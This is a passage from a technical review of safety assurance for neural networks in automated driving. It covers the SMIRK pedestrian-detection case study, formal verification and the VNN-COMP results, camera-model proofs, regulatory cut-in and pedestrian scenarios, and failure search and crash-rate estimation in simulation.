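In the last row of the table, the requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the team tested against 3%. With the safety cage on, the result was 2.3%, which passes the test but fails the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Even a reviewer with no knowledge of neural networks would ask where the 3% came from.

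The cage itself raises a harder problem, because it rejects real people as well as false detections. It cuts false detections within 80 metres from 330, which is too many, to 23, but missed pedestrians rise from 210 images to 2,972. In the published counts by group, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses are images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification set. With the cage on, SMIRK misses him in 3.8% of images and the businesswoman in 0.1%. This matters because road workers have more reason than most people to be standing in the road. The cage probably rejects him because nobody in the development data wore work clothes.

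These misses also cluster. With the cage on, SMIRK misses about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, fewer than 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, about a sixth of the measured share. The clustering may be partly due to a design rule that once the cage rejects an object, the object stays rejected.

**An average can hide poor results for a small group.** In the internal tests, people just entering or leaving the camera's view appeared in 778 of 139,526 images. The network found 78% of them, against 99.9% of pedestrians overall, and they accounted for 169 of its 191 misses. Even if it had missed all of them, it would have missed at most 1.3% of pedestrians within 50 metres, well within the 7% limit. The weakness is visible only because the team reported results by group. A stricter safety case would also set a limit for each group, although this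 would only cover groups that someone had thought to define.

**Test data can resemble the training data too closely.** Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. SMIRK's developers avoided this by keeping each sequence together and giving each set its own pedestrian figures. But every image came from the same simulator, and almost nothing in the background varied except the clouds. The objects meant to provoke ghost braking were plain shapes such as cones and spheres, so they are weak evidence of how the network would respond to a signpost or a deer. Four of the 25 pedestrian encounters also reused a figure from the development set.

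**Labels can be wrong, and so can the score.** The team counted a detection as correct if the predicted box *P* and the labelled box *L* overlapped enough:

area(*P* ∩ *L*) / area(*P* ∪ *L*) ≥ 0.5

In one image the network scored only 0.3, apparently because a single stray pixel of the pedestrian had made the labelled box far too tall. Poorly fitting small boxes around distant children also counted as false detections, although braking would have been right. People usually label real recordings, and they overlook things. A network that detects a pedestrian they missed then scores lower than one that has learned to overlook her.

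**A loosely drawn ODD leaves hazards that no requirement covers.** SMIRK's ODD allows a pedestrian to run towards the car at almost 15 km/h. At the car's top speed, the time to collision then drops below four seconds at about 94 metres, but the numerical requirements only cover distances up to 80 metres. The difference is about 0.6 seconds and probably harmless. Leaving out people behind parked cars would not be harmless. Nolte and colleagues examine a specification for a street with parked vehicles that omits the hidden spaces between them. A car that passes at normal speed meets this specification but cannot stop in time when someone steps out. Once the analysis has found the gap, the requirements must change at every level, from the vehicle, which must respond to hidden road users, to the training data, which must contain labelled hidden areas.

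### Does AI need safety standards of its own?

Safety researchers disagreed in 2025 about how much separate treatment "AI-based" driving systems need. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* described ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as "no longer sufficient" for the risks AI brings. A survey, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), called for an assurance process built around data and found that the car industry had not yet adopted one. ISO/PAS 8800, published four months earlier, already had a whole clause on datasets, so the criticism applies more to the industry's practice than to its standards.

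Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, replied that research and standards separate AI from other software too strictly. In their view, much of the difficulty arises because nobody can foresee every situation on a public road, whether the planner is trained or follows hand-written rules. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as whether a dataset covers enough, why a network gave a certain output, and why a slight change in the image can change the result. But they want a single analysis of hazards and required behaviour to come first, whatever technology the developers then choose. The statistical methods in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise apply for the most part to both trained and hand-written software, with extra care for networks that fit their training data too closely.

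SMIRK's defects support both positions. The confusion between 1% and 3% and the two collisions could have happened with any software. But the missing construction worker could only have happened with a trained component, because the error came from which figures the developers happened to train on, something a reviewer of hand-written code would never think to ask about. The reasonable arrangement seems to be one hazard analysis for the vehicle and additional rules for the trained parts. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) divides the work in roughly this way, applying ISO 26262 to the complete function and its conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models. But even AI-specific rules can become outdated quickly. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles,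 for example where a slow answer delays the steering.

Neither camp has a good method for turning an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the network. ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that this has already been done. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, that cannot be assumed for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. SMIRK's developers took their 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from an agreed limit on deaths or injuries, and then checked in simulation that it was good enough for their car.

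## Checking the neural network itself: tests and proofs

Once engineers have requirements for a trained component, they must check whether the frozen network meets them. They can test it on more inputs or use formal verification, which calculates from the weights what the network will do on every input in some range. Both are easier if the network is simple, so engineers sometimes restrict it first.

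### Restricting the network before checking it

The first of four common restrictions is to split the problem into smaller models. An airbag controller may receive 30 sensor readings from a crash. Nobody can picture a decision rule in 30 dimensions, but experts can check a set of models that use two readings each, because they can draw each model as a map with a region where the airbag fires. Small models miss patterns that appear only in many readings together, which rules them out for most camera work, because two pixels aren't enough to identify a pedestrian.

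Engineers can also compare the network with a reference solution, a simpler model that they have already verified. They can also use the reference's answer and let the network adjust it by a limited amount. If the reference estimates a gap of 40 metres and the limit is 2 metres, the result always lies between 38 and 42 metres. This limits the error the network can add when the reference is right, but prevents the network from fully correcting a large error in the reference.

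Another option is to limit the values of inputs, outputs and internal variables, often to the range in the training data. A limit on steering has to depend on speed. In a car with a wheelbase of 3 metres, one degree of steering causes a sideways acceleration of about 5 metres per second squared at 108 km/h but only 0.15 at 18 km/h. Limits on inputs can miss a completely unfamiliar scene, because every pixel in it still has an ordinary brightness.

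Limits on rates of change suppress sudden errors, such as a steering command that jumps for a single frame, but they also slow correct reactions. If the steering may move by only 10 degrees per second, a 5-degree swerve takes half a second to build up, and a car at 54 km/h covers 7.5 metres in that time. Engineers can also enforce such limits during driving, as a separate safeguard.

### Testing with altered images

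To test a steering network, engineers need the right answer for every test image, and people can only label so many. Automated tests avoid this by comparing two of the network's own answers. An image of a straight road still shows a straight road after a program has added artificial rain, so the steering should hardly change:

|*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *t*

Here *f*(*x*) is the steering for image *x*, *T* is the alteration and *t* is the tolerance. A program can apply thousands of alterations and report every pair of answers that breaks the rule. DeepTest, a tool from 2018, tested steering networks this way by adding rain, fog and blur to images and rotating them.

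The rule works only if the correct response stays the same when the image changes. Rotating an image may change the correct steering slightly, as shifting ALVINN's training images did, and in thick fog the correct response is to slow down. A tolerance wide enough to avoid false alarms therefore also hides real errors.

An earlier tool, *DeepXplore* (2017), searched for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed. It also introduced neuron coverage, which measures how thorough a set of tests is by the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a set threshold. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run, but that measure is of little use for a network because a single image runs nearly all its code. In the DeepXplore experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of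 three networks.

Later studies found little evidence that higher coverage means a better-tested network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test sets with the faults they revealed. One of the newer coverage measures, based on how unlikely a test is given the training data, rose with the number of faults in only three of 30 configurations.

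Coverage can still help to generate tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared tests chosen to raise coverage with gradient-based tests, which make the small pixel changes calculated to alter the output most. The coverage-driven tests were less effective overall. But retraining with the gradient method did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so the two methods seem to find different weaknesses. A low coverage score suggests that the tests are too uniform, but a high score is poor evidence for a safety case.

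### A proof by hand

A very small network is enough to show how formal verification works. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose a car brakes whenever *y* is above 0. Engineers want to know whether it will brake for every *x*₁ from 0.6 to 0.8 and every *x*₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. Testing can't prove that it will, because these ranges contain infinitely many inputs. A single test at *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3 activates both hidden units, so neuron coverage is 100%. That test gives *y* = 0.4, but it doesn't show the lowest value *y* can take within the ranges.

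Interval bounds answer the question by passing the whole range through the network one layer at a time:

1. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and at most 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both are positive, so *h*₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between −0.3 and 0.1. The unit turns negative values into 0, so *h*₂ lies in [0, 0.1].
3. The output *y* is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and at most 0.7 − 0 = 0.7.

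This proves that *y* is above 0 for every input in the range. But suppose the brakes needed a signal above 0.25. The true range of *y* is [0.3, 0.7], so the car would always brake. The calculation can't prove this, because it only shows that *y* is at least 0.2. Its bound is too loose because step 3 combines the smallest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.6, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.8, and no input has both values. Anything proved with loose bounds like these is still true, though some true statements may go unproved.

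Splitting the input range tightens the bound. If *x*₁ runs only from 0.6 to 0.7, the sum never exceeds 0, so *h*₂ is 0 and *y* lies in [0.3, 0.6]. If *x*₁ runs from 0.7 to 0.8, *h*₁ lies in [0.4, 0.7] and *h*₂ in [0, 0.1], so *y* lies in [0.3, 0.7]. The two halves cover every input, which proves that *y* is always at least 0.3.

Better algorithms carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers, so they keep track of the fact that both units depend on the same *x*₁. Over the range in question, *h*₂ never rises above the straight line 0.25(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.075. Subtracting this line from *h*₁ gives

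*y* ≥ 0.75*x*₁ − 1.25*x*₂ + 0.175

The right-hand side is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.25. The straight line therefore closes half the gap between 0.2 and 0.3 without any splitting, but it does not quite prove that *y* is above 0.25.

Programs combine such lines with splitting, and they can also split on a hidden unit by treating its active and inactive states as separate cases. The number of cases may double with each unit that could be in either state, which is why large networks are hard to check. A program can also refute a claim by finding a counterexample, such as *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.3 for the claim that *y* is always above 0.35. If time runs out before the program proves or refutes a claim, the question stays open.

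### What the tools can prove

For networks that process images, engineers usually check local robustness. They take one image and check whether the network gives the same answer on every version of it in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. With ε = 8/255, each pixel may change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, which people would barely notice.

Researchers compare their verification programs every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, proving the stated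 property in 1,982 cases and refuting it in 1,182. The people who propose the questions often adapt them to what the tools can handle, so the 94% doesn't measure how many useful questions about a driving network a tool could answer.

The winner's results on questions related to driving, and on a set from aviation, varied widely:

| Network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
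| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

The traffic-sign results are the most worrying. No tool proved any robustness claim about the three classifiers, and in 36 cases α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that changed the classifier's answer. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal these problems, since two of the classifiers recognised more than 95% of German test signs.

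The object detector did much better, but on an easier task. It processes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and the proof requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object. A detector could pass while also reporting a second object that isn't there, which might cause ghost braking in a system like SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

The size of a network is no longer the only obstacle to proving claims about it. The tool α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these claims allowed only one pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 claims about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers use attention, an operation that weighs parts of the image against each other and is hard to bound tightly. This matters for driving because many recent models use attention. Another tool, ACT,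 reported proofs for all 200 claims, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other sets of claims. The proposers of the transformer set had also removed most claims with a known counterexample, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed.

Developers can train a network so that its behaviour is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way for a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One version, built to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a version built to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A carmaker could not use a detector that is wrong on about four images in ten, even if its developers could prove how it behaves.

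The verification programs also have faults. The organisers penalised one answer from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck came second without a penalty. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Rounding causes subtler problems, because many of these programs treat numbers as exact while computers round them. On the cruise-control network, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 claims and another tool, PyRAT, refuted 17, so they disagree on at least one claim. This is probably because the rules accept a counterexample that holds only within a small rounding tolerance. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

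### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A local robustness proof covers the immediate surroundings of one image. The requirement for a pedestrian detector is much broader:

for every image *x*: if *x* shows a pedestrian, the network reports one

The second half is easy to check, but the first lacks a specification, because nobody can write "shows a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) found no established method for mathematically describing the range of images a system may encounter. Even "is a photograph" is hard to define, since most arrays of pixel values look like noise. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) also raises this difficulty.

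Proving robustness around more images does not guarantee that the network will detect people who look different from those in the images. Proofs around every image in SMIRK's development set would still not have covered the construction worker, because he looked different from everyone in it. Raising ε until the range included him would also bring in countless images without a pedestrian, making the robustness claim false.

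One way around the problem is to describe a single kind of change very precisely. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car at 32 km/h on a highway and on an urban arterial road. They captured pairs of images from the same camera positions, for example one in clear weather and one in fog, and blended them:

*x*(*s*) = *x*clear + *s*(*x*fog − *x*clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

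The verifier then has only one unknown number, *s*, instead of thousands of pixels. At each position, it bounds how far fog of any strength can move the steering from its clear-weather value. The team divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces, much like the split in the small example. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the permitted limit.

They derived that limit from the width of the lane. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side. At speed *v* and with wheelbase *L*, a constant steering error Δδ, measured in radians, moves the car sideways in time *T* by

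*v*²*T*²Δδ / (2*L*)

The team assumed that an error lasts 1.85 seconds before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Over that time, an average error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin.

On the highway, the calculation agreed with the simulated laps in all six combinations of network and condition, partly because the team had chosen the 1.85 seconds by looking at highway laps. On the arterial road, using the same value, it agreed in four of six. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed. The calculation allows the fog or darkness to change strength from one position to the next in the worst possible way, which did not happen in any simulated lap.

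The calculation also suggests that conditions between those tested could be dangerous. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average steering error on the arterial road was 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit in fog at 41% strength. For low sun, the figure rose from 0.37 at full strength to 1.87 at 60%. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in these conditions, but the explanation is doubtful because the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. The error may have been much larger at one bend than the route average, or the car may have drifted sideways, where its camera view no longer matched any captured image. The team has not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

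In one case that passed, the car used its entire sideways margin while driving in low sun with a network trained on all four conditions. The proof bounds only the extra error that low sun causes, not the network's error in clear weather.

### Proofs about camera, network and car together

Each steering or braking command changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can build up. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) points out that local robustness does not address this build-up, and describes sequences of image disturbances that led a network to steer an aircraft off its taxiway. A proof about this closed loop has to model the camera, network and vehicle together over many steps.

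The camera is hard to model because no equation turns a car's position into an image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaced the camera with a generative model, a second network trained to generate the image for a given position. The output of an aircraft's taxiing controller then depended on the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus a little random variation, instead of on 128 pixels. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied a related method to a simulated car, using a learned, compressed description of its front-camera images.

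Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this to a simulated car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance *d* from the image, and another turns the estimate and the speed *v* into a braking command *b* between 0 and 1. After a twentieth of a second, the new values are

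*d*′ = *d* − 0.05*v*

*v*′ = *v* − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40*b*)

Suppose the speed lies between 10.0 and 10.2 metres per second and the verifier can only show that *b* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The next speed then lies between 9.71 and 9.97, so the range grows from 0.20 to about 0.25 in one step. If this continued for several seconds, the range would become too wide to prove anything. The verifier therefore splits the starting conditions into small cells and also works backwards from the collision to find which earlier states could lead to it.

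The team divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using a greyscale camera model from an earlier project, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The earlier project had left 38% of the cells undecided. For a colour camera, the team proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. A failure in a cell does not mean that every start in it fails, and some starts may be too fast and too close for any brakes to stop the car in time.

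These proofs apply to a model of the camera, and no proof shows that the model matches a real camera. The greyscale proof is the most complete, but it relies on the least faithful images. They scored only 0.449 for similarity to the simulator's own images, on a scale where 1 means identical, while images from the team's new colour model scored 0.823.

The network that the team verified in colour was also a substitute. The original benchmark network used attention to estimate distance, with an average error of 0.17 metres. In about 10 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), the team could verify 10 cells with the original but 120 with the simpler substitute, whose average error was more than twice as large, at 0.38 metres.

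Researchers disagree about how much variation a camera model should include. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a model that draws only one image for each position. They argue that random inputs without physical meaning make the verifier consider images that no camera would produce, and their bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a model with such inputs. Akinwande and colleagues reply that a model with one image per position leaves out variation such as lighting, and their own model keeps a few inputs that represent physical conditions. Their model seems the better choice for a car on public roads, because a proof for one kind of light provides little assurance in another.

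Geng and colleagues also train their camera model to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller. This saves effort but could hide a fault. If the controller does not respond to people in work clothes, training puts little weight on drawing them accurately, and the proof would never reveal the omission.

The complete greyscale proof took 1,043 GPU-hours for a camera of 32 by 32 pixels and one stationary obstacle. If a car's network changed every night, repeating the proof each time would require about 43 GPUs running continuously.

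### Proving the planner instead

Engineers can avoid the pixel problem by verifying the planner, which comes after perception. Its inputs are distances, speeds and positions, so engineers can write its requirements in numbers. For example, the planner must brake with a deceleration of at least *a* whenever an object in the lane is closer than *v*²/(2*a*), the distance the car needs to stop from speed *v* at that deceleration.

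The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid each other. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Some of the 186 standard questions about these networks originally took days to answer, and a few attempts never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all of them with a limit of about two minutes per question. Networks of this size can be checked even when the question covers a large part of their input range.

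*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports that experts at a seminar in April 2024 favoured this route. They thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely ever to become feasible, but they knew of successful experiments with decision-making and path planning. They also saw a role for proofs about the monitors and protective software around a network. Their view of neural networks was too sweeping, since verifiers can now prove answers to some narrow questions about them, but they were right that a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" is hard to express in terms of pixels.

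A proof about the planner assumes that the list of objects it receives is correct. If the detector misses the construction worker, the planner can meet its requirement and the car can still hit him. An end-to-end system may have no such list, or it may send learned information to the steering without going through the list. The proof would have to cover that information, but nobody has written down what it means.

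## Testing driving behaviour in simulation and on test tracks

Engineers also test the complete system in traffic situations, because separate checks on a detector and a planner don't show how the car will drive when the two work together. A missed cyclist, a wrong forecast and late braking all show up in these tests as the car getting too close to someone. Dangerous situations are rare in everyday traffic, so test teams stage them, mostly in simulators and less often on closed tracks.

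### Turning a situation into numbers

A test scenario usually starts as a sentence, such as "a car from the next lane moves in close ahead of the automated vehicle". Engineers call this a functional scenario. To make it testable, they replace the vague words with parameters and give each one a range, which turns it into a logical scenario. The automated vehicle might drive at 30 to 60 km/h and the other car at 20 to 60 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres between them. For each test, engineers pick one value from every range to create a concrete scenario.

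One logical scenario contains a huge number of concrete ones. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, which would take a computer 317 years at one second per combination.

The European Commission distinguishes nominal, critical and failure scenarios. In a nominal scenario, traffic behaves as expected, for example when a car signals and moves into the lane 60 metres ahead. The same manoeuvre becomes critical if the gap is only 9 metres, or if low sun dazzles the camera, because the system must act at once to prevent harm. In a failure scenario, part of the vehicle breaks, for example when the radar stops working while the other car changes lanes. Test engineers can imitate such a fault by feeding false signals into a component.

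A system tuned to pass every critical test may brake for things that don't matter. The European track tests therefore also include nominal scenarios, such as encountering a manhole lid or a small branch, in which the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared.

### Where scenarios come from

Many test scenarios come from recorded traffic. Software finds every cut-in in the recordings and stores its speeds and gaps, which also shows how common each combination is. Crash records add events too rare to appear in a few months of recordings, though they mostly show how human drivers crash.

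Experts supply other scenarios by listing each kind of object in the operational design domain (ODD), what it might do and how the car should respond. The Commission's examples include an oncoming vehicle that drifts across the line and a shopping cart in the lane. This method can produce situations that have never been recorded, but only if someone thinks of them. The Commission also wants the parameters of critical scenarios to go beyond values already in databases.

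UN Regulation No. 185, due to take effect in early 2027, expects manufacturers to combine data, expert knowledge and random generation, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. They must also define a measure of how well their tests cover the ODD, set a target for it and show that simulation, track and road tests together are sufficient. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, welcomes the rule. But measuring ODD coverage has much the same weakness as measuring neuron coverage. If a team divides its ODD into 500 combinations of road, speed and weather and runs one test in each, it reaches 100% coverage after testing only one cyclist per combination.

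In 2017 the Ethics Commission proposed a central catalogue of situations that cars had misread. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario information, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN documents. Sharing scenarios has a drawback for learned systems, because developers can train a car to pass a published scenario and still learn little about how it handles similar situations. The European rules reduce this problem by letting the approval authority choose the combinations of speed, target and road curvature for the track tests.

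### One cut-in from description to verdict

The European Commission's rule for cut-ins applies from the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres inside the automated vehicle's lane. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above

*v* / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, β the strongest braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. The vehicle uses up *v*²/(2β) of the gap to lose the speed *v*, and dividing this by *v* gives the first term. The delay ρ counts in full because the vehicle isn't braking yet. The build-up time τ counts by half because the brakes work at about half strength on average during it.

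For most vehicles the rule assumes β = 6 metres per second squared, ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds. If passengers are standing or not belted, it assumes much gentler braking, at 2.4 metres per second squared. The limits, with the gaps they correspond to, are:

| Closing speed | Most vehicles | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4.0 m) | 1.32 s (7.3 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
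| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car, at a steady 30 km/h, cuts in 9 metres ahead. The closing speed is 8.33 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.08 seconds. Because this is above the limit of 0.94 seconds, the automated car must not hit the other one. The rule also requires the other car to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in, which the test team checks from that car's position.

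If the car brakes as the rule assumes, the gap shrinks by 7.9 metres, to 1.1 metres. If the network takes a tenth of a second longer to register that the other car is in its lane, the gap shrinks to 0.3 metres and the automated car still passes. With a delay of two tenths of a second, it hits the other car at about 9 km/h and fails. A system that had predicted the cut-in from the other car's drift could have started braking earlier and passed easily.

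A shuttle bus with standing passengers could hit the other car in the same situation without breaking the rule, because 1.08 seconds is below the bus's limit of 1.90 seconds. The less strict requirement protects the passengers from being thrown about but gives the driver of the other car less protection.

The limits apply in all weather. On packed snow, where a car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the same formula gives 1.64 seconds to lose a closing speed of 30 km/h. An automated car can then meet the 0.94-second limit only by driving more slowly or staying off the road.

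The Commission's requirements for protecting pedestrians depend on the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's speed and whether the pedestrian is visible. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, which is walking pace. If the pedestrian is faster and a collision becomes unavoidable, the system may switch from avoiding the crash to reducing its severity, provided the manufacturer can show that this is safer. If something hides the pedestrian, as when a child runs out from behind a van, the vehicle only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, so it may not stop in time.

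Automated valet parking has stricter limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car parking itself at no more than 30 km/h to avoid every collision with anyone who cuts in, crosses or is in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in awkward spots, such as behind a curve or within a metre of the start of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The test can confirm that the system detects someone of that size, but not that it would detect anyone smaller, and a crawling toddler may be smaller.

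### Searching for failures

Because nobody can run ten billion combinations, engineers use a program to search for the dangerous ones. In the cut-in example, it could score each run by the smallest gap between the two cars. After a few dozen runs, an optimiser estimates the scores of untried combinations and runs those with the worst or least certain estimates. It may find the boundary between pass and fail within a few hundred runs.

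A program that is free to choose anything will soon find crashes that no driver could prevent, such as a car that jumps sideways into the lane one metre ahead. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by looking for the most probable crash. It came from work on aircraft collision avoidance, and researchers applied it to road vehicles in 2018. At every moment, the program chooses disturbances, such as a swerve by another driver or an error in a distance reading. Among all runs that end in a crash, it tries to make

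log *p*(*z*₁) + log *p*(*z*₂) + … + log *p*(*z*ₜ)

as large as possible, where *p*(*z*) is the probability of a disturbance *z* in ordinary traffic. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, one of *z* standard deviations lowers the sum by *z*²/2. A single sensor error of four standard deviations therefore costs 8 points. Four errors in a row of 1.5 standard deviations cost only 4.5, which makes that crash about 33 times as likely. The search will thus prefer a slow drift in the distance reading to a sudden jump, and the drift is probably also what engineers would overlook.

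Search programs that learn by trial and error tend to return to failures they have already found. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, blame this for poor coverage of other failures. Their program records how often it has tried each situation and how certain the result is, and it combines accurate simulators with less accurate ones that need less computing power. They tested it with an adversary chasing a target on a grid, which is very different from road traffic.

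Developers can feed the failures they find back into training, as in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022). After that, passing the same scenarios is weak evidence of safety, so the team needs to search for new failures. If a search finds none, the system may be safe or the search may be inadequate.

### Estimating how often a car would crash

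A list of failures does not tell anyone how common they are. The direct method is to simulate ordinary traffic and count. If a crash occurs with probability *p* per run, the relative standard error after *n* runs is about

1 / √(*np*)

For one crash per million runs and an error of 10%, *n* must be 100 million, which is enough to produce about 100 crashes.

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it makes crashes common and then corrects for the change. Engineers draw scenarios from a more dangerous distribution *q* instead of the natural one, *p*, and weight each run *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). They add up the weights of the runs that crashed and divide by the total number of runs.

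In the ideal case, *q* raises the share of crashes from one in a million to 1%, and every crash has the same weight, 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. After 10,000 runs there are about 100 crashes. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives one in a million again. The error is still about 10%, but the estimate takes one ten-thousandth of the computing.

The ideal fails if the engineers don't know which situations cause crashes. Suppose half the crashes come from hard cut-ins and the other half from something nobody has thought of, such as a bicycle carried on the back of a van. The new distribution makes crashes in hard cut-ins common but leaves the bicycle crashes as rare as before. In 10,000 runs, there is a 99.5% chance that no bicycle crash occurs. The team then reports half the true crash rate and still calculates an error of 10%. If a bicycle crash does occur, it has a weight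 of 1 and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true value.

Long scenarios cause another problem, because the weights of successive choices multiply. If a program makes each of 100 choices 10% more likely than in real traffic, the final weight is about 1/13,800. Small differences between runs then lead to large differences in weight, and a few runs can largely determine the result. The weights also depend on how likely the traffic model assumes each choice is in real traffic. If the model contains half as many hard cut-ins as the road, extra runs won't correct the estimate.

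In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to provoke the car under test. Most moments in traffic have nothing to do with a crash, so to handle long scenarios the team removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The surrounding vehicles learned when a hostile manoeuvre was worth making, and weighting kept the estimated crash rate unbiased. The team then drove a real automated vehicle among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks. The method needed between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the testing that ordinary simulated traffic would have required. Since the other vehicles existed only in software, the tests provide little evidence of whether the car's sensors would have detected them.

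A self-learning fleet would lose much of this saving, because every new version would need its own runs and a distribution designed for the factory version could miss failures that a car learned later.

### How a simulator earns trust

All these numbers describe the simulated car. To find out whether the real car behaves the same way, engineers repeat some of the runs on a track or road. They can then compare the two cars' positions and speeds over time, the share of objects each detects, or the moment each begins to brake.

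Regulators have long accepted simulation for electronic stability control, a simpler function than automated driving. Once a manufacturer has physically tested the function on one version of a car, it can use simulation to cover other versions. The physics of a skidding car is well understood, and engineers can measure most of what the simulation needs. An automated driving system also depends on how a wet road reflects headlights and on what other drivers do, and both are much harder to model.

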